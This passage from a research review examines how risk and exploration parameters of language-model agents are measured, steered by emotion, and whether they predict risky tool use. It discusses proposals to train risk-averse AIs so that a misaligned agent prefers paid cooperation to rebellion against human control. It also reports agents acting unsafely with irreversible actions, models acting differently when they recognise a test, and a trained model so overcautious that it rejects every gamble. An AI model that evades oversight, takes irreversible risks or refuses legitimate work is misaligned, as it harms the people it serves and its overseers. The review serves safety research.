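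Strengthening the emotional wording of prompts did not produce a usable dose-response. Even "mild" fear could almost completely stop the model from gambling, which left little room for stronger wording to have a larger effect. The fitted curvatures were also more extreme and varied more across wordings.

At high strengths, steering made the model less responsive to average payoffs. This would appear as a lower β in a fitted choice model, whether the AI had become reckless or just worse at arithmetic. A tester should therefore include questions with an obviously right answer, such as a choice between $20 and $30, at every strength. Once the AI starts getting these wrong, the other parameters no longer describe its attitude to risk.

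Fear also changed the fitted probability weighting, so that the model treated stated chances of winning as smaller than they were. Since probability weighting and curvature can both explain the same caution, the changes in the two parameters may reflect a single shift. The reported smooth change in the parameter a is good evidence that steering makes this model more cautious, but weaker evidence about why.

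The task with unknown odds is the closest to exploration. The model chose between drawing from an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and drawing from one with an unknown mix. Without steering, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the known urn, and steering it towards sadness weakened this preference, especially at high stakes. But each choice is separate, so the model can't use what it learns about the unknown urn. The result concerns ambiguity preference, which the Horizon task subtracts out, and doesn't provide an estimate of φ.

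These results come mainly from one small model. In the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, fear in the prompt sometimes produced cleaner changes in curvature than steering did. The non-reasoning version mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral about unknown odds. With thinking off, models often ignored the payoffs regardless of the emotion. Thinking apparently made choices more consistent and easier to shift with emotion. Steering only the reasoning, not the final answer, had broadly similar effects, so much of the influence probably passes through the reasoning.

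### Steering an agent that plans

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered an agent rather than a model answering single questions. The agent used Qwen3-8B in three roles: a planner that broke the task into steps, a decider that judged plans and answers, and an executor that carried out the steps with tools. The tasks came from benchmarks of multi-step questions, including HotpotQA and GAIA.

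The researchers described emotion with three dimensions: valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each dimension, they compared the same task with different emotion labels, found the features that changed most, and kept those that changed consistently. They then strengthened or weakened these features on a scale from −10 to 10.

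Overall success was highest at moderate settings on all three dimensions and fell toward either extreme. Compared with the neutral setting, the best settings raised success by 28% for dominance (+3), 17% for arousal (+3) and 16% for valence (−3). These gains are probably overestimates, because Sun and colleagues compared the best of several settings with a single neutral one. If five settings were equally good and each estimate had the same random error, the highest would beat the neutral one by about 1.2 standard errors on average.

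The drops in performance at both ends are also ambiguous, since pushing a model's activations far from their usual values can damage its performance whatever the direction represents. As a check, the researchers repeated the steering with randomly chosen features on a logic benchmark. Accuracy varied by only 3.4% across valence settings, compared with 34.1% for the emotion features. This is good evidence that the emotion features matter more than random ones, but it doesn't show that their effect depends on emotion, since they might also affect something like confidence or answer length. A further control would be to steer equally strongly with features for another meaningful property, such as formality.

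Replanning is the behaviour most relevant to exploration, because the agent drops one approach and tries another. The decider triggered replanning more often at low valence and low dominance. Compared with the neutral setting, replanning was 23% less frequent at a valence of +6 and 46% less frequent at an arousal of +3. Positive dominance reduced replanning by 38% compared with negative dominance.

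Positive dominance also produced 80% more executable plans than negative dominance, so the agent may have switched less because it had fewer bad plans to reject, rather than because confidence made it less willing to explore. The researchers could separate these explanations by showing the decider the same fixed set of plans at every setting. They fitted no exploration parameters, so their results don't show which parameter would have changed.

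### Self-report, prompting and steering

A questionnaire score is easier to obtain than a fitted parameter, and it responds strongly to emotional text. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 at baseline and 67.8 after accounts of traumatic events such as a car accident or an ambush. The average fell to 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the trauma text. Neutral texts raised the score less than the trauma texts and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises.

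These are large changes, but the experiment didn't include any choices with uncertain outcomes. Each question came directly after the emotional text, and "very much so" is a natural reply to "I am tense" after a page describing an ambush. We can tell from the score that the model picked up the emotion in its prompt, but not whether it would also gamble less or try fewer untested scripts. In the Iowa experiment, anger was easy to recognise in the scenes, yet its effects on behaviour were small and inconsistent.

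Strictly speaking, self-report is a measurement, while prompting and steering are interventions. They also test different risks:

| Method | What the experimenter does | What a clear effect would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the model to rate how it feels | The emotional text affects the model's description of itself |
| Instruction to feel an emotion | Tells the model to pretend to be afraid | The model knows how frightened people are supposed to choose and will act accordingly |
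| Emotional scene | Adds a scene that the model itself wrote | The scene, or its subject, carries over into later choices |
| Activation steering | Adds a direction or features linked to an emotion | Something inside the model that is linked to the emotion can influence its choices |

None of these experiments matches the example of a frightened manager writing to a deployment agent. Their prompts present the emotion as the model's own, while the manager's message expresses someone else's. Coda-Forno and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their work. An agent might ignore the manager's fear, try to calm the manager, or take the fear as a hint that the service is fragile. Only the last gives it a reason to run a different script. Steering is even further from the example, because a user can't add vectors to a model's activations. But it can show which internal changes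 could alter a choice, and a tester could then check whether the manager's message produces the same changes.

The model also doesn't need to feel anything to produce these results. Human writing contains many accounts of frightened people playing safe, so a model trained on it can produce cautious choices after a frightening text in the same way that it can continue a story about a frightened character. Steering changes the model's activations directly, but the direction it adds still comes from how the model processes emotional language. A system can represent fear well enough to recognise and imitate it without being afraid. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's questionnaire answers.

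The results also do not rule out feelings. The experiments measured answers, choices and activations, and people who disagree about machine feelings could accept all of these measurements. Testers do not need to settle the question. If an agent runs an untested script on a live service after reading an anxious message, it does the same damage, and its parameters shift by the same amount, whether or not it has feelings.

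## Whether the parameters predict risky conduct in realistic agent tasks

A tester who measures a high φ or low risk aversion usually wants to know what the agent will do with real tools. It might run more untested scripts or take more irreversible actions. A parameter has predictive validity if it forecasts such conduct.

No study seems to have directly tested yet whether the parameters predict risky conduct in realistic agent tasks. In November 2026, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* still left the question to future research and warned that models' answers about lotteries may not predict how they act as agents. The evidence so far addresses only some of the differences between choosing a gamble and making a tool call.

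### From bare gambles to realistic stories

One part of this question is whether parameters from gambles without a story predict choices when the same gambles are set in a realistic one. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* used the bare-gamble baseline from its token experiment to predict each model's choices in thirteen stories about topics such as crop varieties, a pension fund and an AI system's own computing power.

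For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the prediction failed only for the pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than predicted in nine of the thirteen stories. In one of them, it chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even gamble between 10 and 80. An agent that valued independence logarithmically would refuse that gamble only for a sure offer of at least 28, so Opus 5 looks very risk-averse. But it wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake, and that possible errors made the gamble look unreliable. If that was its real reason, a curvature fitted to its choices would reflect its values and its reading of the story rather than its attitude to risk.

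The predictions worked best for models that treat every problem as arithmetic, whatever story it is set in. They may work less well when an agent has only a log of past results, a condition that changed the conversational models' choices in the study by Ge and colleagues.

Models' answers to questions about risk can also differ from how they play. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a collective-risk dilemma, in which players pay into a shared fund and may lose the money they kept if the fund misses its target. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always answered that paying nothing was worth more when the risk of that loss was 10%, and mostly answered the opposite when it was 90%, but the amounts they paid barely changed. A strongly risk-averse player could give both answers and still pay every time, and there were only ten games per model at each risk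 level. Even so, a tester who had only the answers would have expected the payments to change much more.

### Agents that spend experiments on what they already know

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) comes closer to agent work by using a simulated laboratory, where language models search for a good candidate among 160,000 four-letter strings. The agent gets 15 rounds of four measurements, and each measurement returns a candidate's hidden true value plus noise of about 7%. Only the top 7% of candidates work at all, and the program rejects orders for the rest. The agent's score is the true value of the one candidate it names at the end.

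Under this scoring, a measurement earns nothing, so the only benefit of testing a candidate again is a more accurate estimate. In an ordinary bandit, pulling a good arm again also earns its reward. An agent that never re-tests may pick a candidate because of one lucky reading, while an agent that always re-tests will get accurate estimates of only a few mediocre candidates.

Karim and Keon recorded the share of measurements that each agent spent on candidates it had already ordered. This share is a descriptive score, and they did not fit φ, β or ρ. They also ran simple scripts for comparison. One of these, the "guessing rule", uses one measurement each round to re-test its best candidate and the other three to test one-letter changes to it. In the main set of computer-generated candidates, the search starts from a candidate with a value of 6.87, and the best candidate has a value of 8.76.

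| | Share spent re-testing | Value lost by never measuring better candidates | Value lost by picking the wrong one | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

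The models' habits differ greatly, but their final picks are within 0.14 of each other and all worse than the guessing rule's. Gemini 3.1 Pro found better candidates than the other models but often failed to pick the best of them. In 78% of its runs, it chose a candidate it had measured only once.

The models also searched real data on two proteins, with the letters scrambled so that the models could not answer from memory. On one of these, GB1, re-testing was nearly useless because the best candidates' values differ enough for a single reading to rank them. DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested 96% of the time and ended with a pick that had a value of 0.84, while GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested 19% of the time and reached 6.36.

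Across the five models, the share of re-testing on the generated set correlates at 0.96 with the share on GB1, so how much a model re-tested in one task predicted how much it re-tested in the other, at least with the same prompt and interface. Re-testing did not predict results consistently. It correlates with the value of the final pick at 0.26 on the generated set and at −0.89 on GB1. With only five models, both figures are rough, but the difference is large.

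### The same habit can have different causes

Karim and Keon found a practical cause for the heavy re-testing by these three models, which a fitted bandit model would probably describe as aversion to the unknown. When they gave the models a list of ten untried candidates each round, the share of re-testing fell by 18 to 31 percentage points. A summary of past readings changed it by less than five points. On GB1, the list also raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. Without it, they had tried on average only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements.

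A bandit prompt lists every arm, but in the laboratory task, and in most real work, the agent has to come up with its own options. An agent with a high φ in a bandit could still explore very little in these tasks because it runs out of ideas.

Part of the re-testing also looks like simple repetition. In a separate one-round test, the prompt stated that readings were exact, so repeating a measurement could give no new information. Repeats still made up 24% of measurements for Opus 4.7, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56% for DeepSeek V3.1. With noisy readings, these figures rose to between 62% and 95%, so the models did respond to uncertainty, but they already repeated many measurements when readings were exact.

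### More exploration, worse results

Karim and Keon switched on reasoning for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two versions of the prompt for each. In all four combinations, re-testing fell by 7.5 to 12.4 percentage points and the agents tried about four to seven more candidates per run, but their final picks got worse by 0.10 to 0.26 points, or roughly 5% to 14% of the distance between the starting candidate and the best one. Trying more candidates had seemed like an improvement because the agents had been trying fewer than 12, while the guessing rule tries about 29.

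Most of the loss came from the search. The agents measured more candidates, but the best one they measured was worse than before. They evidently chose their new candidates badly, and φ doesn't describe how well an agent chooses among unknown options. A small program that Karim and Keon trained on the task also illustrates this. It almost never re-tests, much like Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it builds new candidates from its best ones and picks better than all five language models on the generated set.

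Another test changed the context by adding one sentence that gave the agent a role in a laboratory. The candidates, noise and scoring stayed the same. Re-testing fell by 6.5 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 9.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.9 for DeepSeek V3.1, and all three intervals exclude zero. This is good evidence that incidental wording can shift how an agent divides its effort in a long task. It is weaker evidence that the role itself caused the shift, because the test used only one such sentence and the control prompt had no neutral sentence in its place.

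The worst outcome of an order in this laboratory is a wasted measurement, so the results provide little evidence about how readily the same agents would delete a database.

### Why a risk-averse agent might be safer

Some researchers want to set an agent's risk attitude deliberately. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues for training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. The argument concerns an agent that turns out to have bad goals and must choose between cooperating with people for a modest, reliable payment and rebelling for a small chance of vast resources. If the agent is risk-neutral, nobody can afford to pay it enough to cooperate, but a small payment is enough if it is sufficiently risk-averse.

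The form of risk aversion matters. Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which a gain of x dollars has the value

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

where α sets the strength. This value rises towards zero but never reaches it, so even an unlimited prize is worth only a limited amount more than a few hundred dollars. The utility curve x^a used so far in this reference has no such ceiling. The table shows the sure payment that an agent would consider equal to a 10% chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise.

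| Prize | Risk-neutral | x^a with a = 0.5 | Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $10.54 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10.54 |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10.54 |

The last two agents look almost the same on small gambles, but only the last one would accept $11 instead of a one-in-ten chance of a trillion dollars. A curvature fitted to small stakes therefore can't show whether an agent has the kind of caution this proposal needs.

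### How far trained risk aversion carries over

Developers can safely train an agent only on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how it chooses when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it took the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and activation steering to 39%. Other small models showed similar effects.

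The trained caution therefore carried over to situations very unlike the training, but unevenly. An agent that cooperates in 70% of such choices still gambles on rebellion in the other 30%, and one successful rebellion would be enough to cause the harm a failsafe is meant to prevent. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the attitude as part of a model's character. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters:

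1. A copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, served as the teacher.
2. The student, without the constitution, wrote answers to open-ended situations about money, computing power, grants and so on.
3. Training moved the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's, until it behaved more as though the constitution were always there.

The students' training included no menus of options with numerical odds, so the format of the test questions was new to them. Four further versions of the test made the decision part of a larger task, required the model to act through a tool call, replaced the odds with words, or removed the menu. Averaged over these four versions, the best students based on the two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original question format. On the two Gemma models, direct training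 did as well or better.

This is encouraging evidence that a trained attitude can persist when the format changes. The "best student" is the best of twelve versions with different constitutions, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. The tool-call test also presents the model with a gamble to accept or decline, rather than a long task in which it must notice a risk on its own.

### Objections to training for risk aversion

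An agent can learn to be too cautious. The student based on Gemma-4-31B skipped the calculation and rejected every gamble in a set that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. An agent this cautious might refuse worthwhile work, including experiments that would make it safer to use.

Training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in power-seeking but recommend further checks, since even a small increase in it could cancel out the benefit of training.

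Another difficulty is that the constitution limits this caution to the agent's own money and computing power. When the user's resources are at stake, the agent is supposed to follow the user's preferences. That makes sense for a financial adviser whose client wants to take risks. But the web service in the deployment example belongs to someone other than the agent, so an agent that had learned this constitution perfectly might still run the untested script on it.

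The proposal also assumes that the agent cares about resources and believes it will receive the payment. Forethought discusses how people could make such offers credible. If an agent wanted something that no payment could buy, its attitude to money would not restrain it. In these experiments so far, "rebel" is a label for a risky option on a list, and no model had to decide whether to evade human control.

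### Actions that nobody can undo

Bandit tasks leave out irreversible actions, which are part of real work and should strongly affect exploration. A player who tries a slot machine that pays badly loses one reward and can go back to the other machine, whereas an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it.

A small change to the deployment example shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 deployments remain and the old script scores 60 each time. The new script will score either 80 every time or 20 every time, with equal probability, and one trial will reveal which.

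- Trying it costs 10 points on average in the first deployment.
- If it is good, the agent gains 20 points in each of the other 19. With an even chance of that, the average gain is 190, so the trial is worth 180 points overall.
- If a bad script also causes damage that nobody can repair, the service stays at 20 for the other 19 deployments. That loses 380 points on average, so the trial is now worth −200.

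The averages and the uncertainty about the script are the same in both cases, so a standard choice model with a fixed φ predicts the same choice in both. But a risk-neutral agent should make opposite choices in the two cases, trying the script only if the chance that a failure is permanent is below about 47%.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or used the changed version. Deleting a sent email after the recipient has read it fails the last condition.

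They use these conditions to sort tools into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools in their list that do more than read, 115 are in R4. The labels are drafts, and a review by one of the two researchers matched only about half of the labels it covered, so this share is a rough estimate. Whether an agent can undo an action also depends on the set-up. An agent can undo a file edit if there is a saved copy, but restoring it may erase a colleague's later work.

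### How safety tests score risk awareness

Safety researchers have begun to vary reversibility in tests of agents. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off 157 records of agents using tools just before a risky decision. They changed one feature at a time, such as whether anyone reviews the action, how many people it affects or whether it can be reversed. This produced 1,249 situations, in which 20 models wrote their next thought and action.

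A panel of three language models scored each reply. It rated risk detection in the thought from D0, where the tested model treats the request as routine, to D3, where it predicts a harmful consequence. It classified the action by type, such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation, proposing an alternative or refusing, and judged whether the action avoided the risk. On a sample that people had also labelled, a larger panel of five models matched the human labels on 79% of the safety judgements but only 68% of the risk-detection levels.

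Leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do the task, and in 27% to 40% when the only safe choice was to stop or change the plan. Changes in context could reverse a decision. When Shang and colleagues removed the review that would have come before the action took effect, models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases where they had previously acted safely.

Recognising a risk made agents more likely to act safely, but did not guarantee it. Llama-3.1-8B acted unsafely about half the time even after spelling out the harm. A validation study should therefore record what an agent does separately from what it writes about the danger. It should also distinguish refusals from careful work, since an agent that refuses everything would look perfectly safe but be useless.

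A bandit meant to stand for agent work needs the same kind of variation. A tester could include pairs of arms with the same average and the same uncertainty, one of which can cause a permanent loss, and add a term to the choice model:

P(arm) ∝ exp{β[Q + φS + ρ·repeat − ψL]}

Here L is the average size of the permanent loss that a pull may cause, and ψ is the weight the agent gives it. If ψ is 0, the agent ignores permanence. L has to take several values to distinguish an agent that refuses any permanent action from one that weighs the loss, because both will avoid a large loss. Both kinds of agent may exist. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, models' choices hardly changed when a story was reworded if it stated a fixed consequence, such as a bridge closing. The researchers suspect that some models treat the threshold for such a consequence as a line they must not cross.

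### Designing the missing study

The missing study would measure each model's parameters and tool use in the same contexts. Each model would play the bandit with permanent losses and choose between lotteries with stated odds. In separate runs, it would act as a deployment agent in a resettable sandbox with an old script, an untested script, a backup tool and a disposable copy of the service. The frightened message, its control and all other contexts would be worded identically in every task, and the memory, thinking mode and system prompt would stay the same.

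The choice of outcome needs care because safety benchmarks rank models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* ranks twelve models on four benchmarks and measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. No parameter could predict all four results well, so it is better to name in advance which conduct each parameter should predict and which it shouldn't.

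| Parameter | Conduct it should predict | Conduct it should not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus φ | Trying the new script when the agent can undo it and many deployments remain | Choosing a script with a long, variable record |
| Utility curvature a | Choosing a script with a long, variable record | Exploring tools when nothing is at stake |
| Inverse temperature β | Rarely using a script with a clearly worse record | Making a backup before a permanent change |
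| Weight on permanent loss ψ | Making a backup or using the disposable copy first | Trying new scripts on the disposable copy |

*Look Before You Leap* provides a measure of undirected exploration. An agent gets 100 steps in an unfamiliar environment with no task, and its score is the share of a fixed list of objects, places and possible actions that it discovers. Comparing this score with φ would show whether φ predicts undirected exploration in addition to risk-taking.

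Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, so the sandbox should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

### Why comparing models is a weak test

The obvious analysis would correlate φ with the rate of untested scripts across models. With n models, a correlation r is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

t / √(t² + n − 2)

For ten models, the critical t is 2.306, so the observed correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The study would have an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the true correlation were about 0.78. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would need about 29 models to have the same chance of a significant result.

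Measurement error makes a correlation between the parameters and risky conduct harder to detect. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If φ has a reliability of 0.6 and the conduct score 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.52, which would not be statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of ten models.

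Even a significant result would be hard to interpret, because models differ in many ways at once. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* found that newer models are mostly closer to risk neutrality, and Shang and colleagues found that leading models act unsafely less often than weaker ones. General ability could explain both trends, so risk neutrality could be correlated with safer conduct without causing it. Models from the same company are also not independent observations.

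Shifts within a model avoid much of this. Suppose each of the ten models completes both tasks in a control context and in six changed ones. Each model then provides six pairs of shifts, one in φ and one in conduct, and its general ability is the same throughout. The analysis would be

shift in conduct = b × shift in φ + model effect + context effect + error

The model effect removes an agent's tendency to respond more strongly in every context. The context effect removes any effect a message has on all agents. This is needed because a message that expresses fear might raise φ and also make agents careful for an unrelated reason. The slope b measures whether the agents whose φ moved most in a given context also changed their conduct most.

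With 60 pairs and these averages removed, a correlation of about 0.29 is enough for statistical significance if the remaining errors are independent. But the individual shifts are imprecise: with 200 runs in each context, the standard error of a shift in the rate of untested scripts is up to 5 percentage points. Ten models and seven contexts would take 14,000 sandbox runs, with each context's 200 runs per model split into perhaps ten wordings of 20 runs each.

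The contexts must also shift φ by different amounts in different models, or there will be no variation between models to correlate. Personas would probably shift φ most, but an agent that simply obeys "be bold" will be bold in both tasks, so the tester should check that the correlation holds when personas are excluded.

A stronger version of the test would change the disposition directly. The models that Dhoot and colleagues trained are suitable, since each has an untrained counterpart with nearly the same abilities. The tester would put both in the sandbox with a budget that belongs to the agent, because the trained models' constitution limits caution to the agent's own resources. If the trained model took fewer gambles on the lottery menu but ran just as many untested scripts, the lotteries would have measured a disposition that does not govern the risks it takes in its work.
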